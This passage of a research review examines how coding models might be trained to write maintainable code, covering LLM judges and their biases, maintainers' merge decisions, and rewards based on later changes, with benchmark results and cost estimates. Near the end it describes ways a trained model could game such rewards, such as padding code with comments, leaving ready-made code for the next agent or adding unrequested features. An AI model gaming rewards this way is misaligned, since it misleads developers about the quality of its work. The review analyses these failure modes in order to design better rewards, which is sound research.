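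Still, the data are useful for training because the two versions of a file are mostly identical, so the model has to learn from small differences, whereas a classifier trained on whole repositories is mostly given large ones.

Paul and colleagues also tested the judges on pairs of correct and incorrect programs that had been altered in ways known to fool judges. The 32B model still picked the correct program 81% to 83% of the time, while the smallest model was close to chance. This test covered only correctness, and in the main experiments they did not train a coding model on the scores. Such training would push the model toward new tricks, and nobody knows how long the maintainability score would stay reliable.

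### What companies report

Meta has used reinforcement learning to train models that review code rather than write it. *A Note on the Code Quality Score System* describes two Llama 3 models that the company trained on examples, with offline reinforcement learning, or both. In offline reinforcement learning, a model learns from recorded outputs instead of producing new ones during training. One model looks for maintainability problems and the other critiques AI-written reviews, while hand-written rules filter out wrong answers. Each week, developers at Meta rated about 60% of the feedback helpful.

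That may be good enough for a tool whose users can ignore a bad comment, but a coding model trained on this feedback would learn any consistent mistakes in the other 40%. Meta's system shows that a company can train a model to judge maintainability in its own codebase, but it was not used as a reward for code generation.

Cosine did use such a reward, according to its account of training Lumen Outpost, a coding model based on Kimi K2.6. The system first checks whether an edit works, then grades it for needless complexity, duplicated functionality, dead code and departures from the project's conventions. It mostly applies penalties, but it also rewards small edits and reuse of existing code. The grading runs in a copy of the surrounding project, so it can catch functions that duplicate existing ones.

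Lumen Outpost scored 5.6 percentage points higher than Kimi K2.6 on Slop-Bench, a relative improvement of about 28%, which implies a rise from roughly 20% to 26%. But Cosine, the vendor, reported this result on its own benchmark and doesn't explain how it computes each grade or how far the benchmark overlaps with the reward. It also compares the finished model only with the original, so some of the gain could come from training on correctness.

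Few other developers have described anything similar. Paul and colleagues observe that work on training language models for code has mostly avoided qualities other than correctness, partly because optimizing several goals together is hard.

### How well judges agree with people

The most discouraging results come from CoReEval, a benchmark of 656 code snippets that people had rated for readability. In *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues (2025) had ten language models rate these snippets under many settings, producing over 1.4 million ratings. With general instructions, the correlation between the models' ratings and people's was 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python and 0.00 for CUDA, a language for programming graphics chips. An older model based on code measurements did slightly better for Java, at 0.31.

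The judges were also too generous, rating 65% of the snippets readable, compared with 44% for people. The difference was largest for CUDA, at 49% against 16%. Under GRPO, this does no harm if the judge is equally generous to every solution in a group, but a correlation near zero means that the judge also ranks the solutions wrongly.

Human raters agree only moderately about readability. Sergeyuk and colleagues report that in earlier studies, one person's ratings typically had a correlation of about 0.5 with the group's average. The Java judges therefore achieved about half the correlation of a typical human rater, and the Python judges achieved only a small fraction of it.

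More detailed instructions changed the judges' explanations more clearly than they improved the scores. *From Metrics to Models* (2026), a conference summary of the same research, reports that listing the criteria developers care about raised the share of explanations for Java tests that mentioned structure from 15% to 94%, but the scores also became more variable. A judge can therefore discuss the right qualities and still rank the code incorrectly.

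These ten models are old (they include GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet) and mostly small (six have seven billion parameters or fewer). The correlations also seem to combine all ten, so some of the models may be better judges than the correlations suggest.

Other studies found much closer agreement. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) introduced SWE-Judge, which combines several judging strategies. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.60 to 0.71 on CoNaLa, a collection of programming requests and Python answers. But the answers are often a single line, so the ratings can have little to do with maintainability.

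Kadam's evidence is more relevant because it concerns maintainability and uses current models. Kadam rated 440 AI-written solutions, and an engineer who had not seen those ratings scored 383 of the same solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 was the main judge.

| Ratings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Kadam | 0.79 |
| Kadam and the engineer | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and the average of both people | 0.72 |
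| GPT-6.1 Sol and the human ratings | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.72 |

The judge agreed with Kadam more closely than the engineer did, which suggests that judges have improved a great deal since the models in CoReEval. Averaging two people's ratings normally makes them more reliable, so it is odd that the judge's correlation fell from 0.79 with Kadam's ratings to 0.72 with the average. If the usual formula for the correlation with an average roughly holds here, the judge's correlation with the engineer was only about 0.5. The judge's standards were therefore close to Kadam's, which may be fine for Kadam's projects but less so for the engineer's.

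The solutions also came from many tasks and four models of different ability. As with composite scores, a judge could therefore reach 0.79 on this sample and still poorly rank the solutions within a GRPO group.

### When judges agree with each other

Karpathy's suggestion of a council of judges assumes that agreement between models is a sign that they are right, but a shared bias can produce the same level of agreement. Suppose two judges' scores have a correlation of 0.72, as in Kadam's study, and the judges are equally accurate. If all the variation they share reflects true quality, each judge's correlation with quality is √0.72, or 0.85. If half of it comes from a common bias, such as a liking for comments, that correlation is √0.36, or 0.60. If all of it comes from bias, the correlation is zero.

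Agreement between judges shows that the score is repeatable and doesn't depend on one company's model. Kadam did a similar check on FrontierCode by rescoring a third of the submissions with a separate judge, whose scores correlated at 0.86 with the official ones. Only comparison with people's judgments, or with what happens to the code later, can show that what the judges agree on is quality. As with composite scores, adding more judges would not remove a bias they all share.

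Language models probably share biases, since they learn from similar text. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, all nine models rated every original Java class readable and gave the highest scores to two classes with plenty of documentation. Half of the models gave identical scores every time they rated the same class, but this consistency does not show that their preference for documentation was justified.

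### Cues that change the score

Kadam cites an experiment in which superficial edits, such as renaming variables or adding comments, changed the scores of every code judge tested. Asking the judges to write tests first did not prevent this. A changed score is an error if the judge is assessing correctness, but it may be right if the judge is assessing maintainability, because a good name or a useful comment makes code easier to change. A harder test is to add a comment that repeats the line below it or describes it wrongly, and see whether the score still rises.

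Judges can also be influenced by cues unrelated to the code. Studies in Kadam's review found that judges changed their verdicts on identical code when the prompt contained certain hints, and that the order of two solutions could affect which one they chose. Developers can reduce the effect of order by asking twice with the positions swapped, and can remove hints by deleting any text that praises the solution it accompanies.

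A bias toward length is harder to remove. One study that Kadam cites found that judges preferred longer explanations of code while developers preferred shorter ones. In another study, on training chatbots with human preferences, rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from that training. A judge that favours long code would make AI-written code even longer, and its length is already the most common complaint about it, but a judge adjusted to ignore length would never penalize padding.

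A small bias can decide the ranking when solutions are nearly equal. If a judge adds 0.3 points for extra comments regardless of their content, a working solution with extra comments will outrank a working solution without them that is 0.2 points better.

### Maintainers' decisions as labels

A maintainer's decision to merge a change, or accept it into a project, is an attractive alternative to a rating because the maintainer has to maintain the resulting code. METR recruited four active maintainers from three Python projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

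METR also resubmitted 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than their test scores on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

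Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes that passed the tests included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to solve the problem. They reviewed 61 passing changes from GPT-5, 60 from Claude Opus 4 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the three models had done about equally well on the tests. But based on the quality label, METR found GPT-5 much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

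Unlike most human contributors, the AI could not respond to feedback, which made the study stricter than real life. However, maintainers did not require the AI to write tests, which made the study more lenient. The maintainers also lacked the usual automatic checks and were reviewing old problems.

The 68% figure shows that merge decisions are noisy, but not random. Maintainers judged about 85% of the human changes to be at least 80% of the way to acceptance, so many of the rejections probably concerned details. A reward based on how close a change is to acceptance would carry more information than a yes or no and produce fewer ties. Training only on rejections for quality would also be more precise, since the other reasons for rejection mostly concern whether the code works.

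Merge records from ordinary projects are less reliable than METR's blind reviews. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of how coding agents fix slow programs, reviews several reasons. In an analysis of 659,501 proposed changes, a contributor's earlier contact with the project raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. Another study found that projects merged 37% of the changes proposed by bots and 73% of those proposed by people. A study of 1,210 merged bug fixes found that a merge indicates little about the later quality of the code.

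The method behind Themis avoids part of this problem. An author's reputation affects which changes get into the data, but each comparison is between the old and new versions of the same file. A reward model that is given only the code also can't favour a well-known contributor. It still inherits the maintainers' mistakes, including any changes they accepted because they trusted the author.

Merge decisions also cover only proposed changes, while good maintenance includes noticing what needs to change. *CodeTaste*, by Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, tested agents on this with 100 large refactorings, which reorganize code without changing what it does. The refactorings came from 87 projects and affected 91.5 files on average. One version of the test gave the agent detailed instructions, and the other gave it only a general area to improve, so it had to decide what to do.

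Agents could carry out well-specified refactorings but rarely chose the ones that people had chosen. Given only the general area, GPT-5.2 scored 7.9% for alignment with the human refactoring, and making a plan first raised this to 15.1%. Some failures were plainly poor judgement. One agent, told to improve a project's organization and naming, only corrected spelling mistakes in class names.

Others may have been reasonable alternatives, since a large project usually needs more than one improvement. A reward for matching the human choice would penalize these too. A safer approach would be to have maintainers compare several proposed refactorings, including the one the project adopted. This would produce the kind of data a Bradley–Terry model needs, and it would let maintainers prefer a different proposal to the adopted one.

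### The experiment nobody has reported

Kadam's review of 628 studies found only five that used a reward model during training to improve readability or maintainability, compared with sixteen that used static analyzers. Studies that use reward models often lack a measure of quality that is independent of the reward. For example, CodeUltraFeedback trained models on a judge's preferences and used GPT-3.5 both to label the training data and to evaluate the results. Kadam found no study of code that checked whether a judge-based reward partly rewarded length.

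No well-documented study appears to have trained a coding model on a reward model for maintainability and then confirmed the improvement with measures not used in training. The closest evidence is the blind comparison by Robeyns and Aitchison, but their reward came from analyzers. Cosine's reward looks more like a reviewer's judgement, but the published result comes from Cosine's own benchmark.

A research group could now train two copies of one coding model on the same tasks, one with tests alone as the reward and the other with tests plus the Themis score. Maintainers who had supplied none of the training labels could compare the solutions without knowing which copy wrote which. If they preferred those from the copy trained with Themis even when both solutions were about the same length, that would be good evidence that the reward had taught the model something besides writing longer code.

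## Using the success of later changes as the reward

A training system could test how easy code is to change by having another coding agent change it, rather than relying on a judge or reward model to predict this. After the model writes a solution, the other agent gets the project with that solution in place, along with new requests. The more of these requests it completes, the higher the reward for the original solution. Bronson Schoen guesses that models write cluttered code because they never have to maintain it in training. If so, rewarding the success of later changes could help.

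This follow-on reward estimates the expected-cost definition of maintainability by sampling. With m later changes, or follow-on tasks, it is:

reward = −(1/m) × Σ cost(change j | code, agent)

When the reward is the success of later changes, a misleading name lowers it to the extent that it hinders those changes, and a harmless oddity has no effect, so nobody has to list faults or choose weights for them.

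### What the estimate assumes

The average approaches the true expected cost only if changes are sampled in the same proportions as users will request them. In the earlier export program example, the agent's results would favour plug-ins if half the sampled changes added a format, but the single function if only a quarter did.

The reward also assumes that what is easy for the agent is easy for whoever will maintain the code. With the even mix of changes, training on the agent's results would teach the model to use plug-ins, which would add ten minutes per change for a human team.

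If the agent is so capable that it completes every later change regardless of the starting code, or so weak that it fails every one, all the solutions in a group get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

Most experiments count how many later changes succeed instead of measuring how much work each one takes, because tests can check success automatically. A change that took an agent five minutes therefore counts the same as one that took an hour.

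### Agents building on agent-written code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do worse when they start from agent-written code than from human-written code. Its method, CodeThread, uses 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. Each task is an issue to resolve in a real project. CodeThread deletes the bodies of the functions involved and has an agent write them again. It keeps the agent's version only if that version passes the project's existing tests and does not already resolve the issue. The same agent then tries to resolve the issue twice, once starting from its own version and once from the developers' original code.

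The table shows how much the success rate changed, in percentage points, when the agent started from agent-written code. It covers the 406 tasks on which all four models produced a usable first version.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
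| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The largest drop, 13.1 points, amounts to 34 tasks, while GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on FeatBench amounts to only two. The average drop over all four models and 406 tasks was about 5.5 points. It was larger for refactoring (8.2 points) than for fixing bugs (4.1).

Patel and colleagues then looked for the cause. In 454 cases, the agent succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other, and in 64% of these it succeeded from the human code. They fitted a logistic regression to the 405 cases with complete data to see which features predicted success.

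Differences in static metrics between the two starting versions predicted almost nothing. The odds ratios for cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and lines of code were all between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no effect. But when the agent's functions differed from the human ones in input validation and error handling, the odds that only the human code led to success were 1.83 times as high, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 2.92. For example, if the human code would otherwise win 60% of the disagreements, it would win 73% of them when there was such a difference.

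Typical differences were an extra check that rejects some inputs, or a default value that hides a problem where the human version would raise an error. These resemble the defensive habits that faul_sname complained about. They suggest that, besides cluttering the code, such habits can change behaviour that existing tests don't check but later work depends on.

But the regression leaves most of the gap unexplained. A language model labelled the differences in validation and error handling, and it traced the failing test to one of these differences in only about a fifth of the failures it examined. The regression also does not rule out an effect from the static metrics. These metrics overlap so heavily that their separate effects are hard to estimate, and the interval for cyclomatic complexity runs from 0.53 to 1.61. The size of the later edit was also a significant predictor, but edit size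 describes the second agent's work, not the code it started from.

### When the inherited code already fails tests

Agent-written code can hinder later work because it is hard to change or because it is broken. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, built a benchmark called SWE-Maintain to separate these two causes. It contains 100 sequences of three real changes each, taken from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Five coding systems, each run with two language models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

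Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they built on their own work (interval 4.1 to 7.2). When the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the difference was 14.0 points. The table groups the pairs by the condition of the agent's own code before the later task.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Passes all tests, from developers' code | Passes all tests, from agent's code | Difference | Difference on the new task alone |
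|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes them, and the next task is not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

Two thirds of the agents' starting versions already failed earlier tests, and later agents almost never repaired them. These cases account for more than nine tenths of the 5.6-point loss. In one project, an agent had to add a function that reads a code change from a text string. Its function dropped the line endings when splitting the text and failed hidden tests. For the next task, the agent found this logic in the project, reused it and failed again. It solved the same task when it started from the developers' code.

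Once the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, there was no measurable disadvantage. The difference in the last row is +2.7, with an interval of −0.5 to +6.1. That slight advantage may be chance, because the two settings also differed by 1.8 points on the first task, where the starting code was identical. When agents succeeded from both starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens on their own code.

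Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt left by agents consists mainly of failing tests rather than code that is harder to maintain. The evidence supports this for short sequences of small changes. The typical project had about 1,700 lines of Python and the typical developer change edited 17 lines, so the study could easily miss structural problems that build up over months.

### How far the two studies conflict

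The overall losses are almost identical, at about 5.5 and 5.6 points. CodeThread includes only first versions that pass the existing tests, and its agents still did worse on agent-written code. But in SWE-Maintain, nearly all of the loss disappears when only such versions are counted.

The results conflict less than the opposite conclusions suggest. If the disagreements among the 406 shared tasks split as they did overall, the interval for CodeThread's average loss is roughly 3 to 8 points. SWE-Maintain's interval for the new task alone runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 1.6, so a true loss of 3 or 4 points would fit both. But SWE-Maintain's stricter measure allows a loss of only half a point, which does conflict with CodeThread.

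The most likely explanation is how much agent-written code each agent had to work with. In CodeThread, agent-written code replaces the functions that the next issue concerns. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks are unrelated to the earlier ones, and 78 change none of the files that the developers' earlier changes edited. If only part of the later work touches agent-written code, any harm from that code will have a smaller effect on the overall results.

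The tests may also favour human code. In CodeThread, developers wrote the tests for the later issue with their own functions in mind. An agent whose function raises a different kind of error could fail such a test even if its code is just as easy to change. Reviewers checked that every hidden test in SWE-Maintain followed from the instructions, which should reduce this problem.

Agents may also remember the published fixes, which fit the developers' original functions. Kadam notes that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because its tasks and answers had entered training data. But three of the four models had similar or larger drops on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended instead, so memory is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Finally, SWE-Maintain used newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which may write code that is easier to build on.

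This suggests that much of the difference in reward between solutions disappears once they pass both the old and new tests. The remaining difference may be small on average, and it will show up mainly when the follow-on tasks touch the new code.

### Longer sequences of changes

Some benchmarks make agents extend their own code through a longer series of changes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 programming problems, divided into a total of 196 stages called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches Python files for text patterns, then extends it to support other languages, search by code structure and make automatic fixes. The agent sees only the current requirements and the code it has already written, so an early decision to build everything around Python makes later checkpoints harder.

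SlopCodeBench also tracks "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function gets a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. If a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 19 and ten 9-line functions with a complexity of 2, the long function has a weight of 190 and the short ones have a weight of 6 each, or 60 in total, so erosion is 190 / 250 = 76%. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the human projects' histories. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 because the agent wrote out nearly the same branches for each of seven command-line options.

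No agent has solved every stage of any problem. In the original study, GPT-5.5 did best, passing all current and earlier tests at 29 checkpoints (14.8%). GPT-6 Astra now leads Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard with 32 (16.3%), a small gain for a much stronger model. The measure is strict, because a mistake at the second checkpoint that is never repaired makes every later checkpoint count as a failure.

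Lower erosion did not make later stages more successful. With instructions to avoid bloated code, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. On the leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 has lower erosion at its highest effort setting than at medium effort (0.50 against 0.70) but passes slightly fewer checkpoints (12.8% against 14.3%). The instructions may have discouraged useful checks along with useless ones, so these results don't prove that erosion is harmless, but they show that rewarding low erosion could train a model differently from rewarding later success.

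MaintainCoder is an earlier project with a similar idea. According to Patel and colleagues, it creates new requirements for competition problems and tests whether the modified programs work.

*SWE-CI* uses real projects instead. Its 100 tasks cover an average of 233 days of development each. One agent works out what the code still lacks compared with the project's later version, another makes the changes, and they repeat this up to 20 times. After each round i, the benchmark calculates a_i, which is 1 if the code has caught up completely, 0 if it is no better than at the start, and negative if it passes fewer tests than before. The final score is a weighted average:

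EvoScore = Σ γ^i a_i / Σ γ^i

If γ is above 1, later rounds count more. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in each of three rounds and another scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The steady agent scores higher overall when γ = 1 (0.60 to 0.57), but the improving agent scores higher when γ = 2 (0.67 to 0.60).

Of the 20 models tested, the Claude Opus models scored highest. Only two models, both Claude Opus, got through more than half of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed, and most models managed this in less than a quarter. As γ rose, the rankings of Kimi, GLM and Qwen models improved while those of MiniMax, GPT and DeepSeek models fell. *SWE-CI* suggests that the rankings changed because the companies train their models differently, but nobody has tested this.

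These scores describe agents rather than code. An agent's progress depends on its own ability as well as on how well the project is organized. A reward has to isolate the effect of the code, which requires giving the same agent the same later tasks from several starting points, as CodeThread and SWE-Maintain do.

### What a reliable comparison costs

Suppose a training system tries n later changes on each of two solutions. If the success rate is near 50%, each attempt has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is:

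√(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n)

For a difference D to be twice its standard error, each solution needs n = 2/D² attempts. With a difference of 5.6 points, that is 2 / 0.056² ≈ 640 attempts. The table gives the number for other differences.

| Difference in success rate | Attempts per solution | Attempts for a group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 13.1 points (largest drop on SWE-bench Pro) | 117 | 930 |
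| 5.6 points (SWE-Maintain overall) | 640 | 5,100 |
| 1.1 points (SWE-Maintain, earlier tests pass) | 16,500 | 132,000 |

The difference between solutions from one model may be larger or smaller than the average difference between agent and human code. But the last row shows the result when a test gate has already removed the broken solutions and only a small difference remains.

Even an ordinary reward takes a lot of computation for this kind of work. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes how a language model was trained, explains that each reward requires an isolated copy of the project and a full test run, after an episode of tens to hundreds of commands. For this reason, the team used only about 4,000 tasks for this stage of training. Basing the reward on the success of later changes adds at least one more such episode per solution.

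*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a figure for estimating the cost. In its benchmark, LibraryDesignBench, an agent writes a library (a set of reusable functions), and three cheaper agents write programs with it. Each program costs about 17 cents. At that price, 640 attempts on each of eight solutions would cost about $890 per training task, or $1.5 million for one pass through 1,700 tasks.

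Testing all the solutions on the same later tasks can reduce the number of attempts needed, because differences in task difficulty then can't be mistaken for differences between the solutions. In SWE-Maintain, the two starting points led to different results in 412 pairs on the stricter measure, about half as many as unrelated tasks would have produced. Matching the tasks would therefore cut the number of attempts from 640 to roughly 330.

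A finer measure than success or failure may help even more. LibraryDesignBench scores each program by squaring the share of tests it passes, then multiplying by its simplicity, which compares its length and complexity with those of an expert's version. A program that passes 80% of the tests at the expert's size scores 0.64, and one that passes them all at one and a half times that size scores 0.67. Across libraries written by different agents, programs passed between 84% and 87% of tests, but their simplicity ranged from 42% to 65%, so a reward based on tests alone would have missed most of the difference between the libraries.

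This score is also fairly precise. Each library gets about 48 trials, and the published interval for the best designer, Claude Opus 5.5, implies that scores for libraries written for the same task typically vary by about three points. Some of that variation must reflect real differences in quality, so the measurement error is smaller. If each trial were scored only as a success or failure, the error would be about seven points. The drawback is that the score relies on static metrics to measure simplicity, although it applies them to the later programs instead of the library itself.

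### Why training may need far fewer attempts

It takes 640 attempts to be confident about one pair of solutions, but training doesn't require that confidence for each pair because random mistakes cancel out over many tasks.

Suppose two solutions succeed on later changes 52.8% and 47.2% of the time, and each gets one attempt. The better solution alone succeeds in 27.9% of cases and the worse one alone in 22.3%. In these cases, GRPO gives the solution that succeeds an advantage of +1 and the other −1. In the remaining half, the results tie and both advantages are zero. The better solution's average advantage is therefore 0.279 − 0.223 = +0.056, which favors the better solution but is tiny compared with the individual advantages.

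The standard deviation of the advantage is about 0.71, so the signal stands out from the noise, with an average twice its standard error, after (2 × 0.71 / 0.056)² ≈ 640 tasks. This is the same number as before, but it now applies to each habit the model has to learn rather than to each pair of solutions. Making one later attempt on each of eight solutions per task, across 1,700 tasks, would take 13,600 attempts and cost about $2,400 at the same price.

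Averaging follow-on rewards works only for differences that recur. If returning a default value instead of an error causes trouble in many projects, the small penalties add up. But the choice between plug-ins and a single function in one particular program may never come up again in the same form, leaving nothing to average. Follow-on rewards are therefore better suited to teaching general habits than to judging unusual designs.

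GRPO can also make the noise harmful because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which scales up small differences once all eight solutions pass the original tests. If four of them then succeed on their single follow-on attempt by luck, that difference counts as much as the difference between working and broken code. Giving the follow-on result a small weight helps only if developers also remove the division.

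### Which change deserves the credit

Assigning the reward is simple when there is one solution and one later change. The solution gets the reward, and the agent that makes the later change doesn't learn from that reward. Longer sequences are harder because if a model makes five changes in a row and the last one fails, a single reward for the whole episode penalizes all five, even if the second change caused the problem and the others were good.

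Developers already train models on long episodes with one final grade. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), an agent's work on one issue can exceed its context window, so it continues from files it has saved. Only the final change counts towards success. Each episode still covers a single task, whereas in maintenance a decision can be harmless for the current task and cause problems only several tasks later.

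Branching the sequence would show more clearly what caused later tasks to succeed or fail. The system could stop at one change, generate eight versions of it and run the same later tasks from each. Everything before that point would be identical, so differences in later success would come from the eight versions and from chance. Repeating this at every step of a long sequence would multiply the computation again.

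Even then, later success doesn't prove that the earlier code helped. An agent could replace a terrible solution with its own, and the terrible solution would still earn a full reward. This seems to be uncommon. When Patel and colleagues checked failed follow-on tasks, the agent had rewritten the function that contained the original problem in only 6.9% of them. But training could make such rewrites more common if the same model learns to write both the original code and the later change. Counting the cost of the later change, as the expected-cost formula does, would remove much of the benefit of rewriting.

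*CODESKILL* (2026) is the nearest published case of training on a reward like this. It trains a model to write reusable instructions for a coding agent, which stays fixed. The reward compares how well the agent performs with and without an instruction. Because the agent may succeed without following the instruction, the reward also includes a rating from an LLM judge.

No published study appears to have trained a coding model on the success of later changes to its own code. Kadam classifies 628 studies by their sources of feedback, which include tests, analyzers, human opinions and reward models, but not later changes. Masud and colleagues found that rewards for generating code from a description are based mainly on whether the code works. It is therefore unknown whether the small, noisy differences measured so far are enough to improve a model.

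A reward that needs no follow-on tasks may capture part of the benefit. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks with a reward that drops to zero if the model breaks any existing test. The model improved on five sets of tasks it had not trained on. If inherited failures cause most of the trouble, as SWE-Maintain reports, a reward like this should prevent much of it. It would not help with changes in behaviour that the existing tests miss, where CodeThread found its clearest signal.

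### Code written to suit the sampled changes

A model trained on follow-on tasks will learn which changes tend to come next. This is partly desirable, since good programmers also prepare for likely changes. But if most sampled tasks add a new format, command or data source, the model will learn to build a plug-in system for everything, including scripts that nobody will ever extend. Because the extra structure doesn't hinder any of the sampled changes, training won't penalize it.

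The model could also start on the next task early. Pan and colleagues found that agents were more likely to benefit from their own earlier changes when those changes touched functions that the next task needed. Their analysis left out tasks that the earlier change had already completed, and CodeThread filters out such cases too. A reward would need the same filter, or the model could earn it by adding features that nobody requested, though the filter would still miss partly finished features.

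A model could also raise its reward by leaving notes for the next agent. Some notes, such as a comment explaining where to add a new format, are good documentation. But a long block of comments with ready-made code for ten possible requests would raise the success rate too, while making the file worse for everyone else. As with any proxy, stronger optimization would make such tricks more likely.

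Designers could take later tasks from the histories of many real projects, keep them hidden and replace them regularly. They could also include tasks that extra structure makes harder, such as removing a feature or changing every format at once. Otherwise, the reward would reflect the benefits of flexibility but not its drawbacks.

Using several agents for the later changes would make it harder for a model to rely on the habits of just one. LibraryDesignBench does this with agents from three model families. All three ranked the same three library designers highest and the same one lowest, and none favoured its own family. So ease of use for agents is at least not specific to one company's model.

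### Ease for agents and ease for people

Agreement among agents doesn't show that people would agree. CodeThread, SWE-Maintain and LibraryDesignBench all had agents make the later changes. Patel and colleagues considered having people build on the agents' code, but that would have required too many developers.

There are good reasons to expect some overlap between what makes code hard for agents to work with and what makes it hard for people. A hidden error, a duplicated rule or a function that silently returns the wrong value can mislead a person as easily as an agent. LibraryDesignBench found that agents wrote too much code mainly because libraries were rigid or awkward to use, and only 14% of the time because a feature was missing. Programmers also complain that libraries written by people are rigid or awkward.

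But agents also work differently from people. GPT-5.6 Luna tended to search a library for the names it expected and missed features with other names, whereas a person might browse the documentation or ask a colleague. An agent can also read thousands of lines in seconds and easily repeat an edit in forty files, so duplication and long functions may slow it less than they slow people.

In another LibraryDesignBench experiment, GPT-6 Astra designed libraries after being told that only agents would use them, and tested its designs on other agents. Its score rose from 44.1 to 46.4. The share of function and class names that matched those in established human-written libraries fell from 19.4% to 13.4%, and in one library, chains of small configuration steps became single calls that did a whole task. People might like these shorter calls, or miss the familiar names and finer control. The benchmark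 doesn't measure which, because Orlanski and colleagues deliberately measured only what helps agents.

A company whose agents do nearly all the maintenance might accept this. But people may have to step in when the agents fail, and by then the code may have shifted towards the agent-friendly patterns that Schoen predicted.

Developers could check for this without putting people in the training loop. They could train one model with the follow-on reward and one without, then have programmers make later changes to code from both. *Echoes of AI*, an experiment in which programmers changed other people's code, shows that such a test is practical. Detecting a 5.6-point difference in success would take about 640 attempts per model. At two hours per attempt, testing both models would take 2,560 hours, a little over a year of one person's work. Recording how long each change takes, as well as whether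 it succeeds, could reduce that considerably.
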